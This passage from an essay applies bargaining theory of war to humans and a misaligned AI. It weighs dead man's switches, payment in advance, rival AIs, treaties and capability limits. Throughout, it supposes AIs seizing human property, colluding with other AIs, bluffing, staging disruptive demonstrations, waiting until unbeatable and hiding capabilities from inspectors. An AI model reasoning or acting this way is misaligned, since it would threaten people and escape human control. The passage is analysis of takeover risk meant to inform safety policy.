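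Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to self-improve would shift some power to the AI. This seems too pessimistic. By Powell's calculation, if a war would destroy 10% of all resources, a concession could raise the AI's chance of winning by up to about 11 percentage points without making war inevitable.

But small concessions can add up. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the side receiving it slightly stronger. That side keeps making demands just small enough that the other would rather give in than fight. They never go to war, but the conceding side ends up no better off than if it had fought at the beginning.

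### Disagreeing about who would win

Even if power never shifted, the two sides might disagree about how strong they were. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, humans think it has a 50% chance, and a war would destroy 10% of all resources. The AI wants at least 63% of the resources and humans want at least 45%, which adds up to 108%, so no split satisfies both. A 20-point disagreement prevents a deal here just as a 20-point power shift would.

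Goldstein thinks disagreements like this are especially likely between humans and AIs. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. A war with AIs might mostly involve computer networks, and weapons that kill people might do nothing to software. Developers also understand little about how their models reach decisions, and models can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations.

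Uncertainty wouldn't prevent a deal if both sides made the same estimate. But AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently, and Goldstein expects many people to be overconfident. A government that sees AIs as tools may not realise that it needs to bargain with them. Each side may also bluff, which is easier when the other knows so little.

The AI could try to settle the matter by demonstrating its strength, but that might weaken its position. If it briefly shut down a city's power supply, engineers would look for the weakness it had used and fix it. If a harmless demonstration didn't convince anyone, the AI might have to risk killing people, which could start the war the demonstration was meant to prevent. A demonstration could also show humans how quickly the AI was improving, which would give them a stronger reason to attack before it improved further.

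Better information might not be enough to end a war either. Powell cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows the other's strength fairly well. Fearon thinks they often keep fighting because neither trusts the other to honour a settlement.

### Do the usual causes of war apply?

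Barnett is more hopeful. He argues that rational parties go to war mainly because they are uncertain about each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises, or want something they can't divide. He sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between humans and AIs.

He is probably right about division, and he may be right that a very capable AI would estimate its own chances well. His case is weakest on promises. If the AI keeps growing stronger, it will lose less and less by breaking a deal, however rational both sides are.

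However, power shifts don't always lead to war. Goldstein notes that a rising state has less reason to demand new terms if it is content with the existing ones, for example because it benefits from trade. But trade would keep an AI content only while human work was still valuable to it.

Barnett also assumes that both parties are rational, but one of his critics doubts that humanity would act as a single rational party, even if every individual were rational. A president who expected to lose an election might gain from a war that was bad for everyone else. Goldstein worries that leaders could use AIs as scapegoats for unemployment. Some scholars think Argentina's government invaded the Falklands in 1982 for a similar reason, to distract people from problems at home.

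### Dead man's switches

Humans could automate their threat to destroy things the AI wants. A dead man's switch, a device that acts when its owner can no longer stop it, could wreck data centres and power stations even after humans had lost.

The switch would have to destroy a great deal to protect a large share. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning, humans could keep 50% only if the war, including the switch, would destroy about half of everything that existed when the AI attacked. A switch connected only to today's data centres would therefore soon destroy far too little.

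Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests a way for great powers such as the United States and China to enforce agreements with each other. Each country would install automated systems that damaged its own side if it broke the agreement. An AI could similarly build a self-destruct mechanism into every new site, so the safeguard would grow with the AI. This would survive a large power shift if the AI could neither disable the mechanisms nor build anything without them. But humans would have to verify both conditions themselves, and Forethought notes that even rival countries might struggle to verify what each other's systems were really programmed to do.

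A switch also needs a trigger that both sides recognise. Goldstein, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that human enemies often limit their wars by observing conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI might have no territory or civilians, which would leave fewer lines to observe. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a physical territory, perhaps Antarctica. A robot army leaving Antarctica would be an obvious breach, but an AI could quietly take control of a bank in London without crossing the border.

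### Payment in advance

The AI could also hand over what it owes before it becomes stronger. An early AI owns very little, so it would mostly have to offer its work, such as designing vaccines, better crops or defences against cyberattacks. If it handed over land or factories instead, it could take them back later.

After a power shift, people would keep what the AI had given them in advance only if the AI couldn't take it back or didn't find doing so worth the trouble. Food already eaten and vaccines already given meet this condition. Defences might be even more useful because they would make the shift smaller, provided the AI hadn't built in a way around them.

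Humans also couldn't demand the AI's future wealth in advance. Forethought makes this point about people who want to bet their shares of resources in space. A third party could hold their money in escrow until the bet is settled, but they can't deposit a star that nobody has reached. A deal that promised humans 1% of the galaxy would face the same problem. Anyone holding a deposit from the AI would also need enough power to stop the AI from taking it back.

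### Several AIs that check one another

If several AIs were about equally strong, each might want to keep the others from seizing what humans held. Suppose humans have half of everything and two AIs have a quarter each. If one AI takes the human half, it will be three times as rich as the other. The second AI therefore has a selfish reason to defend humans, even if humans have become too weak to defend themselves.

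But the two AIs could also attack together and split the human half equally, which would double each AI's share without giving either an advantage over the other. In Thompson's model of rival AIs, too, competition protects people only if the rivals don't collude.

Goldstein suggests making collusion harder by building AIs with very different designs, so that they think differently. He borrows another example from Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. He also suggests giving AIs some political and legal rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries instead of with one another.

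This protection could survive a large shift in power from humans to AIs as a group, as long as the AIs stayed evenly matched and distrusted one another. The distrust might well last, because AIs that agreed to divide human property would also have to worry about who would cheat first. But a single breakthrough could end the balance, and AIs that could inspect one another's code might find it easier to cooperate than humans do.

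### Laws that AIs also need

AIs that owned property and traded with one another would need some way to settle disputes. If they used the same courts as humans, they might leave human property alone to avoid damaging those courts. This protection would survive a shift in power only if it were hard for AIs to take human property without putting their own at risk. For instance, people and AIs could own shares in the same companies under the same rules. Even then, AIs might strip humans of their property rights while keeping their own.

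Goldstein also proposes letting AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. That evidence all comes from human states, and software, unlike human voters, can be copied. If every copy had a vote, a billion copies of one AI could outvote the people of any country except perhaps India or China, and could pass a law taking human property. Humans would need constitutional protections that AIs couldn't repeal, which again raises the question of who would enforce them.

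Forethought considers how great powers such as the United States and China could enforce an agreement by jointly building an impartial military force run by AIs designed to uphold it. In the past, each side would have tried to capture such a force, but Forethought thinks one run by AIs could in principle be tamper-proof. The force would survive a power shift if it stayed stronger than either side.

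Using an AI to enforce a treaty is harder when the deal is with a misaligned AI. If humans could build a powerful AI that reliably followed a treaty, they would already have solved much of the problem that made the other AI misaligned. If they needed the misaligned AI's help to build it, they couldn't be sure which side the new AI would enforce the treaty against.

### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

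Forethought argues that rivals should agree to share future resources while they are unsure who will win. In its example, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Both sides care about how many times richer they become, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. If their chances are even, each would accept as little as 100 guaranteed units instead of gambling, which leaves 9,800 units to divide however they like.

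The table applies this example to an AI and humans, comparing an AI with these preferences to one that values every unit equally. It leaves out the damage a war would do.

| AI's chance of coming out on top | Most humans could get if the AI values every unit equally | Most humans could get if the AI cares about how many times richer it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 60% |
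| 95% | 5% | 37% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |

On average, the gains from a deal shrink as the sides learn who is likely to win. Forethought shows this is true even if one side is already ahead. In that case, the weaker side can offer the stronger one slightly better terms to settle now, and both can benefit.

However, these odds are about who will eventually win, not who would win a war today. If everyone expects the AI to become unbeatable in a year, its chance of winning is already close to 100%, even if humans could easily defeat it now. Humans can use their present strength only if they are prepared to shut the AI down or stop its development, because otherwise the AI can wait.

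An early agreement also has to last after the uncertainty ends. One method Forethought discusses is balanced growth, in which both sides expand at the same rate and retaliate if the other grows too fast. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing and cares about the future, and neither can win with a single secret move. The agreement could also expire after, say, 20 years, but the stronger side would then dictate the new terms, and both might race to be stronger by then.

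Forethought is fairly unsure whether great powers could enforce such a deal, though more hopeful than not. Balanced growth would be harder between humans and an AI, because buying more chips doesn't make human brains faster. Either the AI would have to limit its own growth, or humans would need other AIs they could trust. Balanced growth works by preventing a large power shift, so it can't protect humans after one has happened.

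### Limiting the AI's capabilities

Goldstein proposes preventing the shift in power by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AIs to improve other AIs. If a war would destroy 10% of all resources, humans could bargain for up to 46% from an AI with a 60% chance of winning, but only 11% from one with a 99% chance. Keeping the AI's chance of winning at 60% would therefore preserve most of humanity's bargaining power without relying on the AI's promises about how it would behave once it was stronger.

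In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) models two states that divide territory and also bargain over the weapons and other resources that decide who would win a war. In this model they never fight, however large or fast the expected shift in power would otherwise be, because the rising state gives up enough of its future strength that it will later have no reason to break the deal.

States have done this. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies, even though the United States was on course to overtake Britain. The treaty involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The authority couldn't physically stop either country from rearming, but it could give early warning, and it let German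 industry keep growing. Joint supervision of chip factories might do something similar for AI.

Chadefaux also explains when such bargains fail. Power is difficult to trade away when its source also provides other benefits. China, for example, might not slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. An AI would often face this choice, since the chips, energy and intelligence that help it achieve its goals would also help it win a war. Some capabilities come all at once, like a country's first nuclear weapon, and others, such as knowledge, are almost impossible to give back. Inspectors would also find it harder to detect a much better training method, which an AI could store in a small file, than to count battleships.

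An AI with equally strong rivals might also refuse a limit that it would accept if it faced only humans, because the limit would weaken it against those rivals. Similarly, a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, and an AI company that holds its models back may fall behind competitors that don't.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman present the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* as a way to keep people in control and preserve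 their freedom, not as a bargaining measure.

The limits could still preserve humanity's bargaining power if they kept AIs from becoming nearly certain to win a war. But OpenAI wants to measure progress by how well a model predicts text, and nobody knows what score would correspond to a 60% or a 99% chance of victory. According to Constantin, the proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, and what would happen if a lab broke it.
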